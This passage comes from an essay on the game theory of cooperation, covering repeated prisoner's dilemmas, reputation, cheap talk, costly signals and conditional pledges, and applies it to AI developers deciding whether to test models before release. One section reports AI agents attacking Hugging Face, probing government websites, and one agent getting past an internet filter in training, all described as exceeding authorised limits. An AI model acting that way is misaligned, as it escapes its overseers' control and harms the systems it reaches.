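5. The selfish rival can choose to copy tit-for-tat, and the company will then do at least as well as these minimums. The total of a tit-for-tat player is never more than a − b below its opponent's, so the rival can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
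6. Suppose the company has just cooperated. If the rival defects now, it gets at most a in this round and, having exposed itself, nothing afterwards. If it cooperates, it gets at least b in this round and q(n − 2) + 3b − a in the rest of the game.

Cooperating is therefore better for the rival whenever

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q

For a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and q = 0.1, the right side is 52. With 53 rounds left, the rival gets at most 1.5 by defecting and at least 1.6 by cooperating. If q is 0.01, the right side is 502.

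These numbers don't depend on the length of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10 per cent doubt is enough to make a selfish rival play tit-for-tat for at least the first 948. The company could still defect now and then, but Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. If no other equilibrium would be better for one player without being worse for the other, both cooperate until the game is nearly over.

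Kreps and colleagues say that their bound is not tight, and cooperation can indeed begin to pay in much shorter games. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, consider a population in which a share q are conditional cooperators and all the selfish players defect throughout. A selfish player could instead cooperate until the last of N rounds and defect only then. Against a conditional cooperator that would gain (N − 1)(R − P), and against a selfish player it would lose P − S. The switch therefore pays when

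q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (N − 1)(R − P)]

In ten rounds of the first table's game, a selfish player gains by cooperating at first if the probability that the rival is a conditional cooperator is above 1/19, almost the same as the threshold of 1/18 in an open-ended game with δ = 0.9. If 10 per cent of players are conditional cooperators, it therefore can't be an equilibrium for all the selfish ones to defect from the start.

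A selfish rival acts exactly like a tit-for-tat player for most of the game, so the company learns nothing from the rival's cooperation during that time. After 900 rounds of cooperation, the company should still think there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is bound to tit-for-tat. Cooperation becomes evidence only near the end, when selfish rivals may start to defect. For example, if a selfish rival would cooperate in some late round with a probability of 1/4, a rival that cooperates in that round is 31 per cent likely to be the tit-for-tat type.

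Cooperation can survive even if nobody is deceived. Suppose the company has seen a memo proving that its rival is selfish, but the rival isn't sure whether the company has seen it. The rival keeps imitating tit-for-tat, hoping the company still has doubts. The company pretends to have them because it also benefits if the cooperation lasts. Kreps and colleagues show that one can add further layers of uncertainty. For example, the company may not be sure whether the rival knows it has seen the memo. Cooperation remains rational until near the end as long as the truth about the rival is not common knowledge.

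### Which doubts are enough

A player bound to tit-for-tat follows an unusual decision rule. A company might be unsure only about its rival's payoffs, and Kreps and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty does less to sustain cooperation.

Doubt about payoffs helps cooperation only if each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. Suppose it is common knowledge that the rival has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, while the company might have stag-hunt payoffs. The rival will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so the company will defect in that round too, even if it has stag-hunt payoffs. Backward induction again leads to defection in every round.

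If each side thinks there is a small chance that the other has stag-hunt payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Anyone who defects earlier reveals prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, and both sides defect from then on. But there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation, because a player with stag-hunt payoffs cooperates only if it expects the other to. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round whatever it expects, so a chance of tit-for-tat leads to cooperation in every equilibrium if the game is long enough.

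The result also depends on which unusual type the players have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from the folk theorem, a well-known result about open-ended games. It holds that if players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the first table, that means more than 1 point a round.

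Fudenberg and Maskin prove a similar result for long games with a known end if there is a small chance that players are of some unusual type. Changing the type, without making it more likely, can produce any outcome that the folk theorem allows. For instance, one company might test every year while the other releases early every third year. The first would average 2 points a year and the second about 3.3, so both would do better than under mutual defection. A small chance that the players are of a type that insists on this unequal arrangement could sustain it, just as a small chance of tit-for-tat can sustain equal cooperation.

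Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one can still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how believable the type behind it is. Tit-for-tat is fairly believable, since people often play that way in experiments. But some doubt about a rival's rationality isn't enough for a company to conclude that the rival will cooperate. The company needs to know what an irrational rival might do.

### Experiments with a known last round

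Cooper and colleagues tested the reputation model on students at the University of Iowa. The students played for points that gave them a chance of winning $1, with T = 1000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0. Forty students played 20 single rounds, each with a new partner, in an order that prevented any choice from affecting how a later partner behaved. Another 30 practiced with single rounds, then played two ten-round games, keeping the same partner throughout each game.

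Students cooperated 22 per cent of the time in the last ten single rounds. In the ten-round games, they cooperated 52 per cent of the time with the first partner and 57 per cent with the second. This increase would be expected if selfish players were protecting a reputation.

The pattern within the games fits the model less well. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues used for comparison, selfish players choose at random between cooperating and defecting, and cooperation should start at almost 70 per cent and fall below 10 per cent by the fifth round. Observed cooperation stayed above 50 per cent until the ninth. Even in the tenth round, when a selfish player has no reputation left to protect, players cooperated in 14 of 60 choices. Of the 30 pairs, 27 did something that the theory rules out, such as returning to cooperation after a defection.

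Cooperation by unselfish players alone can't explain the results either. In the single rounds, only 5 of the 40 students cooperated more than half of the time once they had some experience. Unselfish players would have to make up more than 70 per cent of all players to produce the cooperation rates in the ten-round games by themselves. Yet by the formula above, a share of just 8 per cent would give selfish players a reason to start cooperating too. Cooper and colleagues also considered a mixture, in which unselfish players cooperate more because the game is repeated and selfish players imitate them. About 30 per cent of pairs fitted this mixture perfectly, compared with 10 per cent for the reputation model.

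*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) gives more support to the reputation model. Andreoni and Miller varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely players thought an opponent was to be altruistic or irrational. Players responded much as the model predicts. However, people who could not build a reputation also cooperated, which Andreoni and Miller attributed to "homemade altruism" that players had brought with them. In Kreps and colleagues' model, players' doubt about whether an opponent is rational and selfish can be entirely mistaken, but in this experiment it seems to have been justified, as their beliefs about how many of the others were altruistic may have been about right.

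*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt by Camerer and Weigelt (1988) to measure this doubt in a similar investment game. Camerer and Weigelt gave a few second movers payoffs that made them prefer to cooperate. First movers acted as if a further 17 per cent would cooperate without those payoffs. When Camerer and Weigelt removed the special payoffs, a prediction based on 17 per cent fitted the new results surprisingly well. But when Neral and Ochs (1992) changed the payoffs in a similar game, players responded in the opposite direction to what the theory predicted.

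The clearest way to separate imitators from real cooperators is to see what they do in the last round. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, let players make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. A second mover who reciprocated until the last round and then defected was building a reputation, while one who reciprocated even in the last round was not. According to Cox and colleagues, between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so to build a reputation. The best evidence of a rival's type is therefore how it behaved when it had little left to protect, for example when it was about to leave a market.

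### Revealing what partners did before

Cox and colleagues tested the theory by trying to remove the doubt it depends on. Their players played sequential prisoner's dilemmas with T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0. In this game, a selfish second mover should reciprocate at first and start defecting at random as the end approaches. The first mover should keep cooperating only while the probability that the second mover is a tit-for-tat player stays above a threshold that rises to 4/7 in the last round.

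Each person played five games with different partners and then five more with new ones. In the second set, some first movers could see everything their partner had done in the first. The second movers hadn't known their earlier choices would be shown, so they had no reason to behave well in the final rounds of those games, and most of the selfish ones had revealed that they were selfish. If cooperation depended on first movers being unsure whether their partner was selfish, it should have collapsed when they could see this history.

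Cooperation increased instead. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more, but they didn't trust partners with uncooperative records any less. People who had rarely cooperated in the first set tended to cooperate more in the second when their partner's record was fairly poor. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the reputation model. A published record may still leave each player unsure how the other interprets it, so this is weaker evidence against versions with further layers of doubt, in which players who know the truth keep pretending.

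Cox and colleagues propose a simpler explanation. Each player guesses how long the other will keep playing tit-for-tat and plans to defect at the best moment, without considering whether the other is doing the same. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to stop in any round will cooperate until the second-to-last round. A player who reasons this way may welcome a rival with a record of defecting in the ninth round, because that rival will probably cooperate for the first eight.

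An experiment by Kagel and McGee (2014) supports this account. Participants played in teams of two, and Kagel and McGee read the messages that team-mates sent each other. The teams tried to work out when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but they didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Kagel and McGee found no sign that anyone was trying to pass as a tit-for-tat player.

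Players do take the end of the game into account, though. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó (2002) compared games of fixed length with games that had a random chance of continuing after each round. Cox and colleagues report that his players cooperated more in the open-ended games, even when both kinds had the same expected length.

*Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* gives another explanation that doesn't assume irrational types. In this 2016 model, each player privately attaches a premium to mutual cooperation, which may be large, small or negative. A player with a large enough premium prefers to cooperate if its partner will, as in a stag hunt, but can't tell whether its partner has the same preference. Over repeated rounds, it can learn this from the partner's actions. The model predicts some cooperation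 even in a single-round game, and declining cooperation over a longer one, both of which are common in experiments. It explains less well why people would trust partners with poor records.

### Cooperation as players gain experience

If everybody tries to defect one round before everybody else, cooperation should disappear as people play more games. Players who defect in the tenth round will learn to defect in the ninth, then in the eighth, and so on. Selten and Stoecker (1986) saw this process begin when they had students play 25 ten-round games, but Embrey and colleagues point out that Selten and Stoecker took no position on whether it would continue until nobody cooperated.

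Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that the payoffs and length of the game affect how much people cooperate at first, although by backward induction neither should matter. In an earlier version of the study, more than 200 students played between 20 and 30 games each. Most came to use a *threshold rule*, cooperating conditionally up to a certain round and then defecting. With experience, that round slowly became earlier. Embrey and colleagues expected cooperation to vanish eventually, but too slowly to observe in a laboratory session.

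Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much longer experiment. They recruited people online to play 20 games of ten rounds every weekday for four weeks, with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. Partners were anonymous and changed after every game. The 94 people who completed the experiment played about 375 games each.

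For about a week, players gradually began defecting earlier in the game. From the seventh day on, Mao and colleagues found no significant change from one day to the next, and players cooperated in more than 84 per cent of all rounds. Most had settled on defecting in one of the last few rounds. But 36 of the 94 players, whom Mao and colleagues call *resilient cooperators*, almost never defected first. They earned less than the others on every day after the first, so higher earnings don't explain their cooperation.

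Resilient cooperators can explain why the other players' first defections stopped moving to earlier rounds. Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient cooperators and all the rest start to defect in round seven. A selfish player who defects in round six earns 7 in that round and 3 in each of the remaining four, or 19 in total. If she waits until round ten, she earns 27 against a resilient cooperator and 15 against anyone else, which averages 19.8. Waiting is better because her gains against the resilient cooperators outweigh her losses against the early defectors. With no resilient cooperators, she would earn only 15 by waiting, so she would do better to defect in round six.

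Mao and colleagues simulated selfish players who learned from experience in this way. Cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games when 40 per cent of players were resilient cooperators, but disappeared when none were. The critical share was about 10 per cent. Cooper and colleagues' formula gives exactly 1/10 for these payoffs and ten rounds, so the simulated players stopped cooperating altogether at about the point where a perfectly rational player would no longer gain by starting to cooperate.

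The experiment may overstate how robust cooperation is. The players knew that it would last for weeks and could guess that they would meet the same people again, and some said that this made cooperation the rational choice. The payoffs also favoured cooperation. However, a shorter experiment would have overestimated the number of resilient cooperators, because some people who began as conditional cooperators gave up after partners repeatedly cheated them in the final rounds.

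These players could also learn what to expect by reaching the last round hundreds of times with dozens of different partners. A company has only a few rivals and may reach the last round with each of them only once. It has to judge beforehand whether a rival that has always cooperated will cooperate in that round too. It can't tell from the rival's record, because a resilient cooperator and a patient imitator would both have cooperated in the earlier rounds.

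## Talk and costly signals

Before choosing whether to test, a company can tell its rival, "We will test if you will." The message costs nothing to send and binds nobody, so game theorists call it *cheap talk*. One of them, Robert Aumann, argued in 1990 that the rival usually shouldn't believe it.

### Aumann's objection

With the stag-hunt payoffs in the second table, a company does better if its rival tests, whether the company itself plans to test (4 rather than 0) or to release early (3 rather than 2). It will therefore say "I will test" whatever it plans to do, so the rival learns nothing from the statement.

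The argument depends on T being greater than P. If releasing alone were worth only 1, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a company that planned to release early would want its rival to release early too. It would have no reason to promise falsely that it would test, so the rival could believe such a promise.

Experiments partly support Aumann's argument. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found that players who couldn't communicate drifted towards the worse equilibrium, while messages moved them towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what the other did, as Aumann had predicted. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the same conjecture and found that players coordinated well if they sent the message before choosing their own action. So people are often more honest than Aumann's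 argument implies, at least before they have decided what to do.

*Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) cites a review of 37 experiments in which communication raised cooperation by roughly 40 per cent. In theory, cheap talk shouldn't help at all in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate still does better by defecting. The paper also describes a television game with similar incentives, in which contestants who volunteered a promise to cooperate were more likely to do so, but promises made at the host's request did not predict cooperation.

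Bachi and colleagues' explanation is that conversation can reveal a player's real intentions. In their model, each player has some probability of learning the other's strategy while they talk, and can plan to cooperate only if they learn that the other has the same plan. If that probability is 0.3 for each player independently, two players with this plan earn 1.6 each on average with the payoffs in the first table, compared with 1 for anyone who plans to defect. However, the model assumes that nobody misreads the other or changes plans afterwards. Two people talking in a room may come close to meeting these assumptions, but companies that communicate through press releases probably don't.

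### How cheap talk can stop an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström accept Aumann's premise, since every country in their arms race wants its rival to hold back, but they show that messages can still carry information. In the earlier example, where costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and 5 per cent of countries are committed defectors, every country arms if there is no talk.

Both countries can now say either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceful countries said Dove and aggressive ones said Hawk, every country would arm. An aggressive country would rather say Dove, because saying Hawk alarms its rival.

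In the equilibrium they found instead, the countries at both extremes say Dove and those in between say Hawk. Solving their equations for the example gives these groups:

| Type | Cost of weapons | Share of countries | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** | Below 0.19 | 19% | Dove |
| **Fairly tough** | 0.19 to 0.36 | 17% | Hawk |
| **Normal** | Above 0.36 | 64% | Dove |

If both countries say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, normal countries hold back and very tough ones arm.

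The next table gives the expected payoff of each plan for one country of each type.

| Cost of weapons | Say Dove, then hold back if the rival says Dove | Say Dove, then arm | Say Hawk, then hold back if the rival says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1 (very tough)** | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| **0.3 (fairly tough)** | −0.29 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| **0.8 (normal)** | −0.37 | −0.77 | −0.66 |

A very tough country plans to arm and wants its rival unarmed, so it says Dove. A normal rival will then stay unarmed, and 64 per cent of rivals are normal. If the country said Hawk, only fairly tough rivals would stay unarmed, and they make up 17 per cent. A normal country also says Dove, because weapons are so expensive for it that it would rather risk meeting a very tough rival than say Hawk and get into an arms race with every country that says Dove.

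A fairly tough country cares most about doing the same as its rival. Its weapons are cheap enough that it doesn't want to take the normal country's risk, but expensive enough that it would rather not buy them. By saying Hawk, it gives up the chance to arm against an unarmed rival. In return, it always knows what the rival will do, and it saves the cost of weapons when the rival says Hawk too.

This split stops fear from spreading because it removes the countries that would have passed it on. When both countries say Dove, each thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that the other is very tough. A country then arms if its cost is below 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.229 = 0.32. No country that said Dove has a cost between 0.19 and 0.36, so the very tough countries frighten nobody else into arming.

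Hearing "Dove", though, slightly raises a country's estimate of the chance that its rival is very tough, which was 19 per cent before the talk. The message helps only by ruling out countries in the middle of the range of toughness. If rival companies talk in the same way, one that hears a promise to slow down should be no less worried that its rival is a committed defector.

In this example, both countries hold back in about 44 per cent of meetings with talk and in none without it. The figure depends heavily on how many committed defectors there are. It rises to about 65 per cent if they are 1 per cent of countries and to 86 per cent if they are one in a thousand. If they are 8 per cent, the equations have no solution and this equilibrium disappears, because holding back becomes too risky for normal countries.

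Even when the talk works, committed defectors sometimes arm against peaceful countries. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens in every equilibrium in which an arms race is not certain, because a committed defector will never reveal itself. One of their historical examples is the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it. The British had found his true strength hard to judge but thought trusting him was worth the risk.

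There is also always an equilibrium in which both countries ignore the messages and arm themselves, and talk can't help if both have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs.

### A first round that only some players will risk

A company that can't show it is trustworthy by talking may be able to show it by doing something that an untrustworthy company would find too expensive. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) develops a theory of how states can reassure each other in this way. Its main result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

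In his model, two players play two rounds. A trustworthy player has stag-hunt payoffs, and an untrustworthy one has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Each knows its own type and believes the other is trustworthy with probability t. They choose simultaneously in the first round, see what happened, and choose again in the second. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by α, so when α is low, little is at stake in the first round.

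Let a trustworthy player's payoffs in the second round be R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and let an untrustworthy player's be the same except that T = 3 and R = 2. Suppose that in the first round trustworthy players cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect, and that trustworthy players cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first. For this to be an equilibrium, neither type must gain by acting like the other:

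1. A player that cooperates in the first round can win the trust of a trustworthy rival. It then gets 3 in the second round instead of 1, whichever type it is, because a trustworthy player cooperates in return and an untrustworthy one cheats. It meets a trustworthy rival with probability t, so the expected gain is 2t.
2. An untrustworthy player loses α in the first round by cooperating, because it gets 2 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of 1 against a defector. It won't imitate a trustworthy player if α ≥ 2t.
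3. A trustworthy player also loses α by cooperating with a defector, but it *gains* α by cooperating with a cooperator, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Its expected loss is therefore only α(1 − 2t). It will cooperate if α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

When t is below 1/2, the first round therefore separates the two types if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If t is 1/3, α has to be between 2/3 and 2. At α = 1, a trustworthy player expects 2.67 over both rounds if it cooperates in the first and 2.33 if it defects. These figures are reversed for an untrustworthy player. At α = 0.4, an untrustworthy player would do better by pretending to be trustworthy (1.93 rather than 1.67), and at α = 3, a trustworthy player would be too afraid to cooperate.

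The upper limit is always above the lower one, so two trustworthy players can in theory reassure each other however little trust they begin with. But the range becomes very narrow as t falls. If t is 0.1, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25, and if t is 0.01, between 0.02 and about 0.0204. Players who disagree slightly about how much they trust each other, or about how much is at stake, could easily miss it.

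The lower limit also means a token gesture is rarely enough. With t at 1/3, the first round has to matter at least two-thirds as much as the second. The gesture has to be larger when trust is higher, because an impostor is then more likely to meet someone it can cheat later.

Kydd relates the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. American leaders stood to gain from cooperating with a Soviet leader who had changed course, but would have weakened their country by cooperating with one who planned to exploit them. Gorbachev could have made speeches about peace in either case. But he also pulled Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which would have been a much greater sacrifice for a leader who still hoped to expand than for one who did not.

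Gorbachev also freed dissidents and loosened emigration restrictions for persecuted Soviet Jews. These steps did not make the Soviet Union more vulnerable if the United States responded badly, so he could take them even if he had little trust in American intentions. Such signals are not subject to the upper limit on α, but they are informative only if a leader's domestic policies are a good guide to his foreign policies.

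### The model in the laboratory

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. The payoffs were those in the example, with each point worth a third of a dollar. The computer paired players at random and showed each player their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round multiplier α ranged from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. They also stated how confident they were in the guess, then played the second round. Each session repeated the game 24 to 43 times.

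As α rose, both types cooperated less in the first round, but cooperation fell sooner among untrustworthy players. Fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated at α = 0.2 were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 per cent at α = 2. Cooperating also raised a partner's trust more when α was higher. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when α was in the middle of the range. At low α they learned too little from each other's cooperation, and at high α they were often unwilling to cooperate in the first round. These results agree with Kydd's theory.

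Trustworthy players cooperated less often than the model predicts. For 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes (α) and trust (t) that Yoder and Haynes used, the model predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest observed rate was just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. When t was 2/3, the rate reached 54 per cent, at α = 1. When t was 1/3, between 60 and 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

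These figures understate how often individual players cooperated, because a pair counts only if both players cooperate. If each player cooperated independently 73 per cent of the time, about 54 per cent of pairs would succeed. Still, many players gave up money. Trustworthy players defected 43 per cent of the time in conditions where, given how the others actually behaved, they would have earned more by cooperating in the first round. With t at 2/3 and α at 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

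Dislike of risk may partly explain why some trustworthy players defected when they should have cooperated, but the players' guesses suggest that undue pessimism also contributed. After seeing their partner cooperate, these defectors raised their trust by 0.19, while trustworthy players who had cooperated raised it by 0.25. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators, and didn't improve with practice.

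Yoder and Haynes connect this result to *offensive realism*, a school of thought in international relations which holds that states must assume the worst about each other. They reject it as an account of what rational states should do, but think it may describe how some people behave. Political leaders and company directors may or may not be more rational than students. Either way, a company planning a costly gesture should allow for a rival who remains suspicious despite having good reason to believe it.

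Making the gesture in public carries a further risk. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study two groups whose members meet repeatedly and sometimes wrongly remember the last meeting as a conflict. One side can pay to send a private reassurance. If the price is too low, hostile groups send it too, and if it is too high, nobody does. At prices in between, private messages prevent some conflicts between peaceful groups and don't prolong any that start. If the message might leak, a reassurance that publicly succeeds can lead later generations to expect peace and keep it, while one that publicly fails can leave them permanently distrustful.

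### When a player rewards every act of cooperation

In Kydd's model, an untrustworthy player has a reason to pretend to be trustworthy, because a trustworthy rival will reward it in the second round. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) examines what happens when a state can choose how strictly to reciprocate. A state that always answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility gives hostile rivals a strong incentive to cooperate, so it learns less from a rival's cooperation. If it reciprocates less strictly, cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions, but the state loses cooperation it could have had from hostile rivals in the meantime.

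In the example, suppose t is 1/3 and α is 0.5. An untrustworthy player that pretends to be trustworthy loses 0.5 in the first round. If trustworthy players always reward first-round cooperation, the pretender gains 2/3 in the second round, so pretending is worthwhile. If they reward it only half the time, the gain falls to 1/3 and the untrustworthy player defects in the first round.

This result is theoretical, and the article illustrates it with British foreign policy before the First World War. It fits the repeated games in which a selfish player imitated tit-for-tat until nearly the end and its partner learned nothing about its type. A company that only wants its rival to test this year should therefore promise to match whatever the rival does. If it needs to know how the rival will behave later, when the stakes are higher and there may be no next round, it learns more when the rival shows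 restraint with no reason to expect a reward.

### Costly signals by AI developers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for failing to follow through, and describes four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
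|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | If it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test and evaluate models |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| **Instalment costs** | Later, over time | Accepting continuing verification, or accounting for the use of AI chips |
| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but it can recover some later | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

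However, an expensive signal doesn't by itself distinguish trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones. In Kydd's model, cooperation in the first round does so because an untrustworthy player loses more by cooperating than a trustworthy one. A testing facility costs the same whoever builds it, and a developer indifferent to safety may build one too if the good publicity is worth the money. Such a developer may also invest in more interpretable models because they could be easier to repair and sell. Ongoing verification is more promising because a developer that plans to cheat later loses the opportunity by accepting verification, while one that plans to comply gives up much less. CSET adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so the intended audience can misread even a sincere signal.

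OpenAI took several expensive steps in 2026 that its rivals might have read as signals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

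On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). AP's report on the pause links it instead to OpenAI agents' probing of American government websites in the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

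A developer that cared nothing for safety would probably have done most of the same things. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has to stop the agents whatever it thinks about the wider dangers of AI. A model that exceeds its authority is also a faulty product that few businesses would want to buy.

The breadth of the pauses is better evidence. An indifferent developer might have repaired the filter, restarted the one run that had gone wrong and left the rest alone. OpenAI instead said it would stop nearly all such work on its most capable models, while its rivals could keep training theirs. But it also said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how demanding that condition is, and if OpenAI resumed within days, it would have given up little by pausing.

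Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a belief, shows how much the incidents matter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is serious about safety, and that after incidents like these a serious developer would pause with probability 0.95 and an indifferent one with probability 0.7. A pause would raise the rival's belief only to 58 per cent, while carrying on would lower it to 14 per cent. Now suppose there had been no incident, and that a serious developer would pause with probability 0.2 and an indifferent one with probability 0.01. A pause would then raise the belief from 50 to 95 per cent.

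These probabilities are all invented, and a rival who thought indifferent developers were less likely to pause would learn more from OpenAI's pauses. But a developer can reveal little by doing what almost any company would have had to do, even at great expense.

The pauses also leave open whether OpenAI is a conditional cooperator, because they are evidence only of how it responds to danger from its own systems. A rival considering a joint slowdown needs to know whether OpenAI would hold back a model that had passed its tests if a competitor also held one back. OpenAI could show this by delaying such a model on its own, but it would then lose sales and part of its lead even if no competitor followed.

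## Pledges that bind only if others join

A company that doesn't want to hold back alone can sign a pledge that takes effect only if its rivals sign too. Economists call this an *assurance contract*. Crowdfunding websites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. For companies considering six months of tests, it would work like this:

1. Somebody writes down what each signatory has to do, and how many companies, or which ones, have to sign.
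2. Each company signs or doesn't. Nobody has to do anything yet.
3. If too few sign by the deadline, the pledge lapses and the companies that signed are as free as before.
4. If enough sign, every signatory has to test, and a court or some other authority punishes any that releases early.

### The two tables with an enforced pledge

Suppose there are two companies, both have to sign, and the punishment is harsh enough that neither would break the pledge. If the pledge lapses, both release early. The payoffs to one company are then as follows:

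| | Rival signs | Rival doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma: sign** | 3 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: don't sign** | 1 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt: sign** | 4 | 2 |
| **Stag hunt: don't sign** | 2 | 2 |

In both games, the company gains 2 by signing if its rival signs, and loses nothing if its rival doesn't. If s is the probability that the rival signs, the expected gain is 2s, so signing is worthwhile whenever s is above zero. Without the pledge, the company needed a 2/3 probability that its rival would cooperate in the stag hunt, and cooperating was never worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Signing may have small costs, such as legal fees. If they come to 0.1, signing is still worthwhile if s is above 5 per cent.

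If each company is certain that the other will refuse, neither has a reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a *dominant assurance contract*. A sponsor promises that if the pledge fails, everyone who signed will receive a small bonus, so signing is the better choice even for a company that expects nobody else to sign.

An enforced pledge also makes the rival's type matter much less. A rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs will sign because it gets 3 from joint testing and only 1 from a joint early release. A rival that wants to be ahead will sign too. In the simultaneous stag hunt, a weight of k = −0.25 on the rival's payoff was enough to end cooperation, but at k = −0.3 a company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs still values joint testing at 2.1 and a joint early release at 0.7. Only rivals that would rather race than have everyone hold back will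 refuse, such as a leader that expects to win.

### After the signatures

If nobody enforces the pledge, signing it doesn't change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company still gets 4 by releasing early while its rival tests, so the pledge is only cheap talk. In the stag hunt, a company wants to keep its word if it is at least 2/3 sure that the other will. Signing may make both companies more confident that the other will, but Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies to signatures too.

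Weak enforcement has different effects in the two games. Let f be the expected penalty for a breach, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains exactly 1 by breaking the pledge, whatever its rival does. A penalty of 0.9 therefore changes nothing, and a penalty of 1.1 is enough to make both companies keep their word. In the stag hunt, the cooperation threshold becomes

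p* = (2 − f) / 3

Here every increase in the penalty lowers the threshold, which falls from 2/3 to 1/3 when f is 1 and to zero when f is 2.

### How a pledge can fail

Sometimes a key rival never joins. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force. A pledge that never takes effect does no direct harm, but it lets insincere players look cooperative. A company that is sure somebody else will refuse can sign without expecting to have to keep its word.

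A signatory may also cheat, leaving the honest company with 0. If there had been no pledge and both had released early, the honest company would have gotten 1 in the prisoner's dilemma or 2 in the stag hunt. An unenforced pledge can therefore leave a trusting company worse off than no pledge.

Even honest signatories may disagree about whether the condition for holding back has been met. Suppose two companies with stag-hunt payoffs agree to pause if their models become dangerous. One sees danger, but the other may look at the same tests and sincerely conclude that it can carry on. If the chance of that is more than 1/3, the first company should carry on too, although neither would break its word. Vague terms also protect cheats, since a judge can't easily punish a company for breaking a rule when honest companies interpret it the same way the cheat does.

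### How many companies should have to sign

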